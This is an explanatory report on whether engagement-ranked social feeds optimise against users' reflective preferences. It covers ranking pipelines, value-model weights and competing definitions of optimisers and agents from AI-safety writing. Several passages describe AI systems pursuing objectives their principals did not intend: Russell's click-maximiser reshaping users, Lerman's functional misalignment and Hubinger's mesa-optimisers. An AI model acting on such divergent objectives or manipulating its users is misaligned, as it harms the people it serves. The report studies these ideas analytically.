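# Does the attention economy optimise against human preferences?

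## What is the attention economy, and what is it accused of?

The attention economy is the market in which services compete for people's time and attention and sell it, mostly to advertisers. Newspapers and broadcasters worked this way long before the internet. The recent debate is about social networks and video services such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter), where most users pay nothing and software picks what each person sees next. Critics say that this arrangement serves a goal other than its users' own and harms them as a result. Defenders say that it gives people what they choose. Both sides appeal to what people want, but they mean different things by it.

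The economic idea predates the web. Herbert Simon, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978, set it out in a 1971 essay on organisations in an information-rich world. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints the passage. Simon compared information to rabbits. His neighbours had bought their daughter a breeding pair, and as rabbits multiply, lettuce becomes scarce. Information similarly uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and people have to choose where to direct their attention. Simon also thought that the reader bears most of the cost of information. He told friends to work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including the time they spent reading it. The answer usually alarmed them, but not enough to make them cancel, and Simon allowed that the paper might still be worth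 it to them.

Simon concluded from this that a good information system should cut the time a manager has to spend taking information in. A service funded by advertising has the opposite incentive, because the longer people stay and the more often they return, the more advertisements it can show them. It also competes with other apps for people's time.

Users and the advertisers who pay for the service therefore have different concerns. A Lawfare article on ranking at Instagram lists brand safety as a common worry of advertisers, who do not want their ads next to harmful material. Users may care more about enjoyable posts, accurate information and some control over what they see.

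The company most wants to know which posts will keep a person coming back next month, but it cannot observe that post by post. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* that platforms instead use engagement, meaning clicks, comments, shares, viewing time and other behaviour that they can record immediately. Engagement is a proxy for whether people will come back, because someone who engages today is more likely to return and bring in advertising revenue later.

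### How a feed is made

Software that chooses and orders the items a user sees is usually called a recommender system. Companies keep much of the detail private, but *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes a standard design, pieced together from company blogs, employees' papers, journalism and leaked documents.

It begins with moderation, in which automated filters remove items that break the law or the platform's rules, or flag them for a lower place later on. Millions of items may remain, too many to examine closely, so a fast, fairly rough model cuts them to about 500 that might interest the user. A slower, more accurate model then scores each of these, and the software sorts them from highest to lowest. Because the model scores each item separately, posts by one author or about one outrageous story can fill the top of the list. A final step re-ranks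 the list as a whole to spread out authors and topics. Instagram's Explore page, for instance, penalises successive posts from the same account. A different recommender system chooses the advertisements that appear between the items.

The number of candidate posts for a feed varies by platform. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the finished feed back through the code that X released in 2025 to the components that produce it. They put the number at about 1,700 each time a user opens the main feed, some from accounts the user follows and some from accounts they don't.

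Most of the dispute over engagement concerns the scoring stage. For each user and each post, a ranking model (the trained part of the recommender system) estimates the probability that the user will like the post, comment on it, share it and so on. Engineers train the model on past behaviour to predict these actions accurately. Narayanan, in his Knight First Amendment Institute essay, summarises the method as asking how similar users engaged with similar posts. Behaviour counts for more than age, location or stated interests simply because there is so much of it. He calculates that a person who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years leaves a record covering more than half a million videos.

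He also says that, contrary to a common picture, very little human insight into what hooks people goes into the ranking, which finds patterns in behavioural data. Social media companies have hired hundreds of psychologists, but their knowledge is useful mainly for designing the apps. The ranking systems' individual predictions are not very good. On most platforms users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. The systems do much better in aggregate, at predicting what large numbers of people will respond to or at matching an obscure video to the few who will like it.

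A set of predictions is not yet a ranking, since somebody has to decide how much a comment is worth compared with a like. That decision sits in a formula which some platforms call the value model. Thorburn and his co-authors gave an illustrative one, and Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical article on feeds and authenticity, reproduces it with its weights:

Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

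Pr stands for probability, and dwell time is how long the user will probably spend looking at the post. The terms with a plus sign represent engagement, and those with a minus sign are penalties based on estimates that the post belongs to a category the platform wants to discourage. Suppose two posts are competing for the top place and all the penalties are zero.

| | Weight | Post A, prediction | Post A, points | Post B, prediction | Post B, points |
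|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Share | 10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Dwell time | 4 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| Total | | | 2.55 | | 2.26 |

Post A ranks above post B, although the user is twice as likely to like B. Comments account for most of the gap, and the formula gives grateful and furious replies the same points. With the other weights unchanged, B would overtake A only if a like counted for more than 6.8. A penalty can reverse the order much more easily. If the system estimated a 3% chance that A is clickbait, A would lose 0.30 and drop to 2.25, slightly below B.

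The penalties are one reason why "optimising for engagement" is shorthand. No large platform ranks by engagement alone, as Thorburn and colleagues point out. Platforms also set the weights on engagement in different ways. Staff may adjust them as priorities change, or a platform may personalise them for each user. Google and LinkedIn have used an algorithm to search for the weights that do best on some overriding measure, such as how many users stay, which makes clicks and comments only a means to that end.

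X has published its actual weights. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, reported the values in the code as of August 2026: around 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, a quote or a share by private message, 4 for a follow, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. These weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of actions that have already happened, so they don't mean that one copied link is worth forty likes. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the same code, adds that rare actions need large weights to affect the score at all. The largest weight it discusses, 234, is a penalty applied to the predicted chance that the viewer will report the post.

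Such disclosures are recent and incomplete. Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 places in X's 2025 release where the running code relied on models, services, lists or settings that the company had left out. Outsiders know much more about the general design of these systems than about the numbers they use.

### Retraining and live tests

What users do with today's version of a feed becomes training data for the next one, and engineers keep testing changes on live users. The standard method is the A/B test, in which the company gives a modified version to a randomly selected group, leaves a comparison group on the existing one, and compares what each group does, such as how many people open the app on a given day. A version that wins on the company's chosen measures can replace the old one. Algorithms called contextual bandits automate some of this work by running comparisons and adjusting the system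 as results arrive. The whole cycle of collecting behaviour, retraining, testing and keeping the winners, which this report calls the training process, favours whatever the tests can measure.

App companies are bad at measuring effects that take months to appear. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan imagines several people who quit an app. One finds the recommendations dull, and another enjoys them but feels bad after a couple of hours. Ordinary tests detect both problems because these users soon stop opening the app. A third person is content for six months and then concludes that the app has done them no lasting good. Most tests don't run that long, and by then the company has made so many changes that it has no good way to tell which was responsible.

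Companies do run longer tests for important decisions. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year. Critics can take this as proof that a short test may reward a change that eventually puts people off. Equally, it shows a company looking further ahead and learning that the change was bad for business too. No test of any length would catch damage to society at large, because a feed that harms an election harms it both for users who see the change and for those who don't, so comparing the two groups shows no difference.

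### The accusation and the reply

The best-known critics come from the technology industry or from AI research. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, argues that it is unfair to tell users to show more self-control when large teams of engineers are working to wear it down. James Williams, who also worked at Google before turning to philosophy, compares these services in *Stand Out of Our Light* (2018) to a navigation device that keeps taking its owner to the wrong place. He argues that the services are designed to increase time spent and clicks, which are hardly anyone's goals in life. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that a system built to maximise clicks may change its users so that their clicks are easier to predict.

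Harris's complaint involves people who know what they are doing, while Russell's applies even if nobody intends anything, as long as a learning system has the wrong objective. A system's objective is the quantity it is built or selected to increase.

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, gives the fullest version of the argument that doesn't assume bad intent. She uses "functional misalignment" to mean a structural mismatch between what algorithmic systems optimise and what people want, need or value. The systems work as designed, and the problem is the signals they optimise. She traces the mismatch to three mechanisms that reinforce one another.

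One is a bias in what platforms can observe. Psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic reactions ("System 1") from slow, deliberate judgement ("System 2"). Fast reactions are more frequent, more alike from person to person and easier to predict, so a model trained on behaviour learns mostly about them. Narayanan's essay gives the example of YouTube, whose researchers explained in 2016 that they trained their model on what people watched rather than on thumbs-up clicks or surveys, because they had orders of magnitude more data on watching. If a viewer swipes past a doctor's reminder about flu shots and lingers on an angry video, both reactions become evidence for the model, even though the viewer may later regret watching the video.

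Lerman's next mechanism is the feedback loop. People's behaviour produces data that shape the algorithm, which determines what they see and so affects how they behave. This loop can make small early differences very large. The remaining mechanism is collective. When millions of people use the same kind of system, their interactions can produce effects such as polarisation or a false idea of what others believe, even if each prediction about each user is accurate.

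Lerman cites MusicLab, an online experiment in which people evaluated songs by unknown artists, to show that the feedback loop needs only a simple mechanism. The site ranked songs by earlier downloads, with no personalisation. A few songs came to dominate, but which ones differed widely between identical runs, and a song's quality, as measured in a control group, poorly predicted its success. This is good evidence for the feedback loop. It also complicates the case against the platforms, because MusicLab was not selling anyone's attention. If a simple popularity chart can produce such arbitrary results, a bad outcome on a social network is not by itself evidence that something there is working against the users.

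Her framework draws on other people's experiments, and she is more convincing on how a mismatch could arise than on how large it is. She acknowledges, for example, that researchers still debate whether social media causes poor mental health. But unlike ordinary complaints about bad recommendations, her framework implies that more data and better models would not help. A system that predicted engagement perfectly and then maximised it would succeed at its task but leave the mismatch in place, and possibly make it worse.

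Platforms answer that people choose what they use. On this view, nobody has to open TikTok, so the time people spend there is the best available evidence that they want to be there. Economists call preferences inferred from what people do "revealed preferences". In his Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan reconstructs how engineers apply this reasoning. If someone proposes ranking work-related posts higher during office hours, an engineer questions whether the company should decide that for users. If people secretly want to goof off, the algorithm will let them, and if they want posts about work, it will learn that without help.

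This defence rests on more than self-interest. Jonathan Stray, who co-wrote the account of the ranking pipeline above, says in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* that ranking by engagement helps platforms keep users over the long term and is not universally bad for those users. Doing without a ranking algorithm also has drawbacks. Instagram has reported that by 2016, when it still showed posts in chronological order, people were missing 70% of what was in their feeds. Narayanan, a critic of engagement ranking, credits recommendation algorithms with finding him videos about restaurants in Princeton, a town too small to support its own food account.

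The weak point is the step from "people keep coming back" to "people are getting what they want". Simon's friends kept subscribing to their newspaper, which is evidence that they wanted it, but they were alarmed at what it cost them. Their alarm hints at something closer to what philosophers call a reflective preference, meaning what a person wants, or wants to want, on considering the matter. Critics of the platforms usually have reflective preferences in mind, but the platforms' data are nearly all about preferences shown through behaviour.

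### Four claims in one

The claim that the attention economy optimises against human preferences contains four claims: that there is an optimiser, that it has a goal, that the goal diverges from what people want on reflection, and that the system works against those wants. Each can be true while the next is false, but people on both sides often argue for or against one as if that settled the rest.

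An optimiser is a system that steers outcomes towards a target. The software that sorts 500 posts by score is a modest one, and the cycle of retraining and testing is another. The accusation could also be aimed at the company or the market as a whole, so anyone making it has to say which they mean.

To be goal-directed, a system must also behave in a way best explained by the pursuit of some outcome, and it must adapt when its usual way of achieving that outcome stops working. A fixed formula for sorting posts does not meet this standard. If a platform removed the comment button, the formula would keep adding up the old predictions about comments until somebody retrained the model or rewrote the formula. The managers, however, would notice the fall in traffic and try something else.

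A system can pursue a goal without working against its users' wishes. Navigation software is persistent and adaptable when it finds a way round a closed road, but the driver chose the destination. Whether a feed's goal diverges from what its users want has to be settled by evidence. The gap may be wide for some people or some kinds of post and negligible for others, and the answer will depend on how researchers find out what people want on reflection.

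"Against" is the strongest word in the claim that the attention economy optimises against human preferences. If a feed keeps people up later than they would like, but sleep plays no part in how the system gets its results, the lost sleep is a side effect. The system would be working against its users if overcoming their wishes were part of its method, for instance if it learned which message best brings back a person who has decided to quit. Harris's picture of engineers wearing down self-control requires this kind of opposition, but Lerman's account, which is about divergence, does not.

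## What makes a system an optimiser?

In computer science, an optimisation algorithm is a program that finds the input that makes a function's output as large or as small as possible, or nearly so. Engineers use the word more broadly, for instance for getting a nail factory to make more nails for the same money. *The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) starts from these two uses and asks what connects them. The phrase "a system that steers outcomes towards a target" covers both, but, depending on what counts as steering, it may also cover a thermostat, a tree and a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley.

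Most attempts at a stricter definition have come from AI safety researchers, some of whom worry that programmers might build an optimiser without realising it. Much of the debate took place on LessWrong and related forums, and readers made several of the best objections in the comments.

### How unlikely was the result?

In *Optimization* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an optimiser as a system that brings about results that would be very unlikely by chance. He proposes measuring its power by how small a share of the possible outcomes meets the target at least as well as the one that occurred.

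Optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ all possible outcomes)

The logarithm expresses the answer in bits, and each extra bit halves the size of the target. Picking the best of 1,024 options gives 10 bits, since 1,024 is 2¹⁰. Picking the second best of eight gives 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good. Twenty bits is roughly a one-in-a-million result.

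Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla. Almost every way of arranging its 10²⁹ or so atoms would produce something that isn't a car, so a working Corolla is strong evidence of an optimiser. The optimiser is the team that designed the car, and the car is what they optimised. Later definitions depend on this distinction.

Counting outcomes works when they are all equally likely. For other cases, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) replaces the share of outcomes with a default probability, the chance of doing at least this well if nobody acts. If a plant had an even chance of surviving the winter unaided, a gardener who keeps it alive contributes one bit of optimisation.

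The formula therefore needs a ranking and a baseline, and neither is easy to supply. An observer can always invent a ranking after seeing the outcome. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has about a one-in-a-billion chance, so a mind that wanted exactly the sequence that came up would have exerted 30 bits of optimisation power. Yudkowsky responds in a follow-up, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), that a supposed preference must make events easier to describe or predict. In the coin example it doesn't, because stating the preference takes as many bits as stating the sequence. By contrast, a chess player facing the computer Deep Blue can't predict its moves, but supposing that it aims to win lets the player predict that it will win.

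Choosing a baseline is harder. One reader of MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel imagines two buttons side by side, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, yet the formula assigns far more optimisation power to pressing the first. A default probability helps a little, since it can reflect that tacos are easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert. But the reader objects that working out such defaults is nearly the whole problem of saying which results are hard to achieve.

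Another commenter on Yudkowsky's original essay pointed out that a measure that ignores the resources used will usually favour exhaustive search, which tries every option and is impractically slow. Yudkowsky had already suggested dividing the measure by those resources, and he reserves the word "intelligence" for optimisation that is efficient in this sense.

A ranking also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) shows that this matters when results are uncertain. With four equally likely outcomes, a system that always achieves the second best scores 1 bit. One that achieves the best half the time and the third best otherwise averages about 1.2 bits, and so looks more powerful. But the second system is clearly worse for someone who finds the second best outcome nearly perfect and the third best worthless. Averaging bits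 assigns a value to each place in the ranking, and those values may not match anyone's preferences. The essay also points out that somebody has to decide when to measure, because a system may make things worse for a while to make them better later.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) avoids some of these problems by starting from a numerical target instead of a ranking. It defines an optimiser as a mathematical rule that takes a target function, a starting probability for each state of the world, and a number k for optimising power, and returns a new probability for each state. When k is zero, the probabilities don't change. As k rises, the expected value of the target never falls, and as k grows without limit, nearly all the probability ends up on states where the target is close to its maximum.

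One rule that qualifies multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(k × value), then rescales the results so they add up to one. If two states worth 0 and 1 start out equally likely, the better one ends up with a probability of 73% at k = 1 and more than 99.99% at k = 10. This definition is good for proving theorems about what a powerful optimiser would do with a given target. It is less useful for deciding whether an unfamiliar machine is an optimiser, because the person deciding would have to supply the target, among other things.

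### Would the target suffer without it?

A simpler test drops the probabilities and compares the world with and without the system. By this test, a system optimises for a quantity if that quantity is higher than it would be if the system did not exist or its parts were scrambled at random. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, argued against such definitions in 2018 with two counterexamples that later writers often revisit.

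A bottle cap passes the test as an optimiser for keeping water in the bottle, because without it the water would spill or evaporate. But the cap is just a rigid object that somebody made for that purpose. Yudkowsky's requirement that a supposed preference must help with prediction gives a fairly good reason to exclude the cap, since anyone who knows its shape and material can predict what it will do without assuming it has a preference.

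The other is Filan's own liver, which is too complicated to dismiss in this way. It helps keep him alive and able to work, so if it stopped working or its parts were scrambled, he could not earn money and his bank balance would fall. The liver therefore counts as an optimiser of his bank balance, which is absurd.

Filan later found cases with the opposite problem, in which an optimiser fails the test. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adapts a thought experiment that philosophers use in arguments about moral responsibility. Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so, unaware that a chip in her brain would have forced her to shoot him if she had decided against it. She seems responsible even though she could not have done otherwise. In Filan's version, he is playing the board game Go, thinking through possible moves and choosing those that make a win more likely.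 He doesn't know that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him and will take over if he plays badly or drops dead. Removing Filan would improve his side's chances, so he fails the test, even though he is plainly trying to win and doing so competently.

A reply to the essay disputes this. If Filan cared only about his side winning, then not letting Shin play was a failure to optimise, and if he wanted to win by himself, he was optimising for something else. The reply concedes that this reasoning could excuse any behaviour, since whatever someone does is a perfect way to achieve the goal of doing exactly that, and suggests allowing only fairly simple goals. It also admits that this restriction doesn't deal well with mistakes. Filan didn't know that Shin was there, and it seems wrong to infer from his ignorance that he had a different goal.

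### Searching for the best option

The bottle cap example led other researchers to look at how a system works inside. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A route planner would meet this definition if it generated several routes, estimated how long each would take and returned the quickest.

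The person who designed the bottle cap was an optimiser, because they searched through possible tools for one that holds water in. The cap itself isn't an optimiser, because it doesn't compare anything. Hubinger and colleagues apply the same reasoning to machine learning. When engineers train a neural network to label photographs, the training algorithm searches through possible settings of the network's internal weights for ones that produce few errors. This makes the algorithm an optimiser, but the finished network usually isn't one, because it turns a photograph into a label without comparing alternatives.

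Some networks might be optimisers, however. If planning works well for a task, training may produce a network that plans, and this network would have an objective of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimiser and the algorithm that produced it the base optimiser. They compare this to evolution. Natural selection produced plants, which follow inherited routines, and humans, who search for ways to get what they want. What humans want differs from what natural selection favoured; some people, for example, choose not to have children. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a teaching text, still uses the term and explains it in terms of internal search.

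Hubinger told AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk, that the definition is deliberately "very mechanistic". He cares about search because it gives the system's criterion a great deal of influence over the output. A route planner that compares thousands of routes by time will find the fastest one even if that route passes a school gate, so a small flaw in the criterion can have large effects.

This definition handles Filan's examples well. The liver doesn't search through ways of making money, and Filan does search through Go moves, whoever is standing behind him. But nobody has shown that search is what matters. Hubinger and colleagues want to identify systems that push the world in a consistent direction, and they acknowledge in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for that. The definition is also harder to apply to a trained network than to a search someone programmed,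 because nobody wrote the network's procedure and someone has to find it among the weights.

### Returning to the target after a disturbance

In his essay, Flint takes nearly the opposite approach, looking at how a system responds to interference and ignoring how it works. He defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting points, the "basin of attraction", towards a much smaller set of target states, even when something disturbs it along the way.

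His main example is a short program that calculates the square root of two by finding the number x that makes (x² − 2)² as small as possible. At each step it works out the slope of this function, 4x(x² − 2), multiplies the slope by 0.001 and subtracts the result from its current estimate. At a starting estimate of 1 the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004. The estimates keep rising, by smaller and smaller steps, and settle at about 1.41421.

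Suppose somebody overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running. The slope there is 84, so the next estimate is 2.916, and the program gradually returns to the same answer. Flint points out that this is unusual, because changing a variable in the middle of most programs makes them crash or give a wrong result.

Flint treats every number the computer can store as a possible starting point, but the basin is smaller than that. If the program starts at −1, it settles on the negative square root of 2, −1.41421. If it starts at 100, the next estimate is about −3,900, and the estimates keep moving further away until they are too large for the computer to handle. The definition still holds, because he says every basin has an edge beyond which the system stops moving towards its target.

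A building crew is an optimising system in the same sense. If someone knocks down a wall overnight, the crew rebuilds it the next day, and the finished house still matches the blueprint. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimising system, since moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A satellite is not one either, but for a different reason. A nudge puts it into a slightly different orbit, and it does not tend to return to the old one.

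Flint suggests three ways of comparing optimising systems:

- **Robustness** is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be. A ball in a valley will roll to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, but a barrier will stop it. Add a robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom, and the combined system can deal with the barrier too.
- **Duality** is how clearly the system divides into a part that optimises and a part that it acts on. A robot moving a vase divides neatly. A tree doesn't, although it will grow back after someone cuts off its branches, or even its trunk.
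- **Retargetability** is whether a tiny change can give the system a new target. Altering a few memory cells could make the robot put the vase somewhere else. No comparably small change would make a ball settle halfway up a valley, and changing the shape of a tree's leaves would mean editing the DNA in all of its cells.

Robustness makes optimisation a matter of degree, so Flint can call the ball in the valley an optimising system without claiming that it resembles a robot. He can also use robustness to exclude the bottle cap. A capped bottle keeps water where it already is, but if someone moves a drop outside, nothing brings the drop back, so the target set is no smaller than the basin.

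He agrees that a person trying to make money forms an optimising system together with the surrounding economy, because the person can get round many obstacles. More surprisingly, he thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the person's liver is the part doing the optimising, like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Some systems divide into an optimiser and the thing it optimises and others don't, so in his view "is X an optimiser?" may have no answer.

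### Objections to Flint

Mathematicians already had a term, "attractor", for most of what this definition describes. In dynamical systems theory, which studies how things change over time according to fixed rules, an attractor is a set of states towards which a system moves from many starting points. Flint acknowledges the connection, but one reviewer of his essay argues that his definition adds very little to the concept of an attractor. The reviewer considers even the clause about disturbances redundant, because a disturbance that leaves the system inside the basin only gives it a new starting point. That seems logically right, though disturbing a system is still a useful way to find out where its basin is.

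The same reviewer's more serious complaint is that the definition leaves out learning. On the reviewer's account, an agent can pursue an outcome in many environments without knowing in advance which one it will be in. If attractors count as optimisers, then bacteria optimise for infection and a warming planet may be optimising for heat. Pandemics and runaway climate change are dangerous, but in different ways from a capable AI system, and they need different remedies. Dovetail Research, which studies the theory of agents, accepts in its wiki page *Defining optimization* that attractors are optimisers, but considers most of them boring and agents the interesting ones.

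John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, objected that Flint's definition leaves out programs that find the answer in one step. To minimise x² − 6x, a program can work out that the slope is 2x − 6, set this to zero and return x = 3. This solves an optimisation problem without producing any intermediate estimate that someone could disturb. Flint replied that purely one-step methods are rare in practice, because even the formula for a quadratic equation needs a square root, which computers find by repeated approximation. Wentworth was not persuaded, because the repetition in such cases solves a smaller problem inside the original one.

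A reader tried to defend the definition by treating the memory where the program stores its answer as the system. That memory could start with any number in it but always ends up holding 3, so it moves from a large set of states to a small one. Wentworth pointed out that the same is true of any program that reliably produces an output. If this is a fair application of the definition, then a program that prints the date also counts as an optimiser.

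That exchange shows that the definition does not specify how much smaller than the basin the target set has to be. A researcher at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory raised the same problem in comments that a colleague passed on to Flint. Without a threshold, two people could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is an optimiser.

### Selection and control

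Abram Demski (2019) argues in *Selection vs Control* that people use the word "optimiser" for two different things, selection and control. He was responding to Hubinger and colleagues, whose definition, in his view, covers only one of them.

He calls it selection. A selection process can try options directly, get feedback on each and move on to another, and only its final choice matters. Trying an option does not use it up or make the others worse. His example is simulated annealing, a standard computer method that generates and scores one candidate solution after another.

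His example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which uses its sensors to adjust its course. It takes only one path, and each turn affects which turns are available next. A later essay, *Control vs Selection*, contrasts the missile with an imaginary device that can teleport its owner to any point in space and back. Someone using the device to look for a target could inspect one place after another before choosing.

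The difference affects how well Yudkowsky's measure works. An investigator studying a selection process can count the options and compare the selected one with one picked at random. With a missile, the alternatives are flights that never took place, so the investigator has to decide which were possible and how likely each was.

Demski arranges his examples roughly by how much they resemble agents. A bottle cap has no sensors and cannot act. A thermostat measures the temperature and corrects it. A plant is like a very complicated thermostat, with no single place where its target is recorded. A guided missile may keep a simple model of where its target is, but if it steers by a fixed formula and does not compare possible courses, it isn't an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Demski thinks that excluding something so capable needs more justification than they gave, since a powerful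 controller could do serious harm without searching through plans.

Selection and control often occur together. A chess program is a controller during a game, because it cannot take a move back, but it chooses each move by searching through thousands of possible continuations. It searches within its model of the game, while the result depends on what the opponent actually does. A planner with a bad model can therefore be excellent at selection and useless at control. In other cases, selection comes first and produces a controller, as when evolution produces a plant or engineers train a network in simulation to control a robot.

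Demski tried several ways of making the distinction precise and found exceptions to each. One proposal was that in control, earlier choices change what later ones can achieve. This doesn't hold for a gambler choosing among slot machines whose odds never change. Demski still counts this as control, because the gambler wins or loses money on every pull and has to weigh trying a new machine against sticking with the best one so far. He preferred to say that in selection only the end result matters, while in control every result along the way does. Evolution is an exception to this, because it is clearly selection but its intermediate results are living creatures. He ended the essay by saying he was still somewhat confused, and wondered whether selection and control might be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system.

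### What counts as evidence

The field has no accepted definition of an optimiser. Dovetail Research's wiki says that people tend to feel they know optimisation when they see it. Anyone trying to establish that a particular system is an optimiser therefore has to choose a definition, and that choice determines what they need to find out.

| Definition | What an investigator has to establish |
|---|---|
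| Optimisation power | A ranking of outcomes that helps to predict events, and how likely an equally good result was by default |
| Comparison with the system's absence | What happens to the target when someone removes or scrambles the system, including whether anything else takes over |
| Internal search | That the system contains a set of options, an objective and a procedure for comparing the options by that objective |
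| Flint's optimising system | That the system reaches the same small set of states from many starting points and after many kinds of disturbance |
| Demski's selection | Which options the process tried, how it scored them and which one it kept |
| Demski's control | How the system responds to what it senses, and how its results compare with those of other courses it could have taken |

Whether an observation shows that a system is an optimiser depends on the definition. If a room returns to 20 degrees every time someone opens a window, the thermostat, heater and room together are an optimising system in Flint's sense, and the thermostat is a controller in Demski's. Hubinger and colleagues' definition depends instead on the internal mechanism, and an ordinary thermostat doesn't meet it because it has a target temperature and a switch but no search.

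## When does a system pursue a goal, and when does it merely have an effect?

A thermostat that holds a room at 20 degrees also raises the gas bill. Most people would call the temperature its goal and the bill a side effect, although it causes both just as reliably. Arguments about feeds need the same distinction. A feed may make some people angrier and help others find a restaurant, but it is a stronger claim to say that it aims at either result than to say that the result occurs.

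The word "agency" can cover both pursuing a goal and merely having an effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that agency in a very broad sense is virtually everywhere, since anything that changes something else acts on it. Philosophers usually reserve the word for intentional action. This narrower sense is closer to what critics of the platforms mean, but it seems to require a mind, and few people want to settle whether software has one before discussing what a feed is doing.

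The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can justifiably attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict what the system does, without first having to find the goal inside it. He called this approach the intentional stance. An observer treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do whatever such an agent would do. He contrasted this with the physical stance, in which an observer predicts the system's behaviour from its construction and the laws of physics.

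Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room close to the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. The third example is a game-playing program, for which they use the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. This network can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be an enormous list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and lets us predict a great deal. So the intentional stance can suit a system that does no internal search, which Hubinger and colleagues would not call an optimiser.

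### Agent or device?

Orseau and his co-authors turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a rule that maps its inputs directly to outputs, and an "agent" by a goal, from which the observer works out suitable actions. The observer then asks how probable the recorded behaviour would be on each kind of description, averaging over all the rules and all the goals under consideration. If the two kinds start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

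P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

The test case was a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device description assumed that the triangle reacted only to the square in front of it and to its own last move. The agent description assumed that it was heading for one of the balloons and sometimes made mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles, the device description fit far better. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable on the agent description, which makes the probability of an agent 99.9%. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough, because the balloon was hard to reach and simple reactions explained the path even less well.

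Two other runs show how much the classification depends on the alternatives the observer considers. In one, a triangle followed the walls, and the rule "turn right at a wall" explained its path better than any of the four goals, though an observer might have thought it was trying to avoid the walls. In the other, the triangle set off towards the magenta balloon and then turned back for the green one. An observer who allowed for changes of mind would classify it as an agent, but one who assumed a single fixed goal would classify it as a device. The paper allows for this by describing its probability as subjective and dependent on the observer's background knowledge.

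*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises a different problem. The calculation considers only what a system actually does, and something can suit an outcome perfectly by accident. The paper's example is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, and so reduces the flow of water about as well as anything could.

### Would it behave differently if the world did?

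They propose changing the world and seeing whether the system adapts. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing what to do in each situation, if its actions had different consequences. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock blocking the pipe would stay as it was if somebody widened the pipe, and water would flow past it.

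They work through an example in which a mouse stands on the middle of three icy squares. The cheese has a 90% chance of being on the right and a 10% chance of being on the left. The mouse goes the way it intends 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. Heading right therefore wins the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and heading left with probability 0.30. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, a mouse that has learned about the change, perhaps over many trials, will head left. It will also switch if the cheese is usually on the left.

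The mouse responds to changes in both the ice and the cheese, but it wants only the cheese. An experimenter can show this by giving the mouse cheese wherever it ends up. The mouse then has no reason to take the ice into account, so its position was only a means of getting cheese. The accusation that platforms work against their users depends on the same distinction between a means and a by-product.

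The result also depends on whether the system has a chance to learn about the change. If an electrician rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. By this test the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes.

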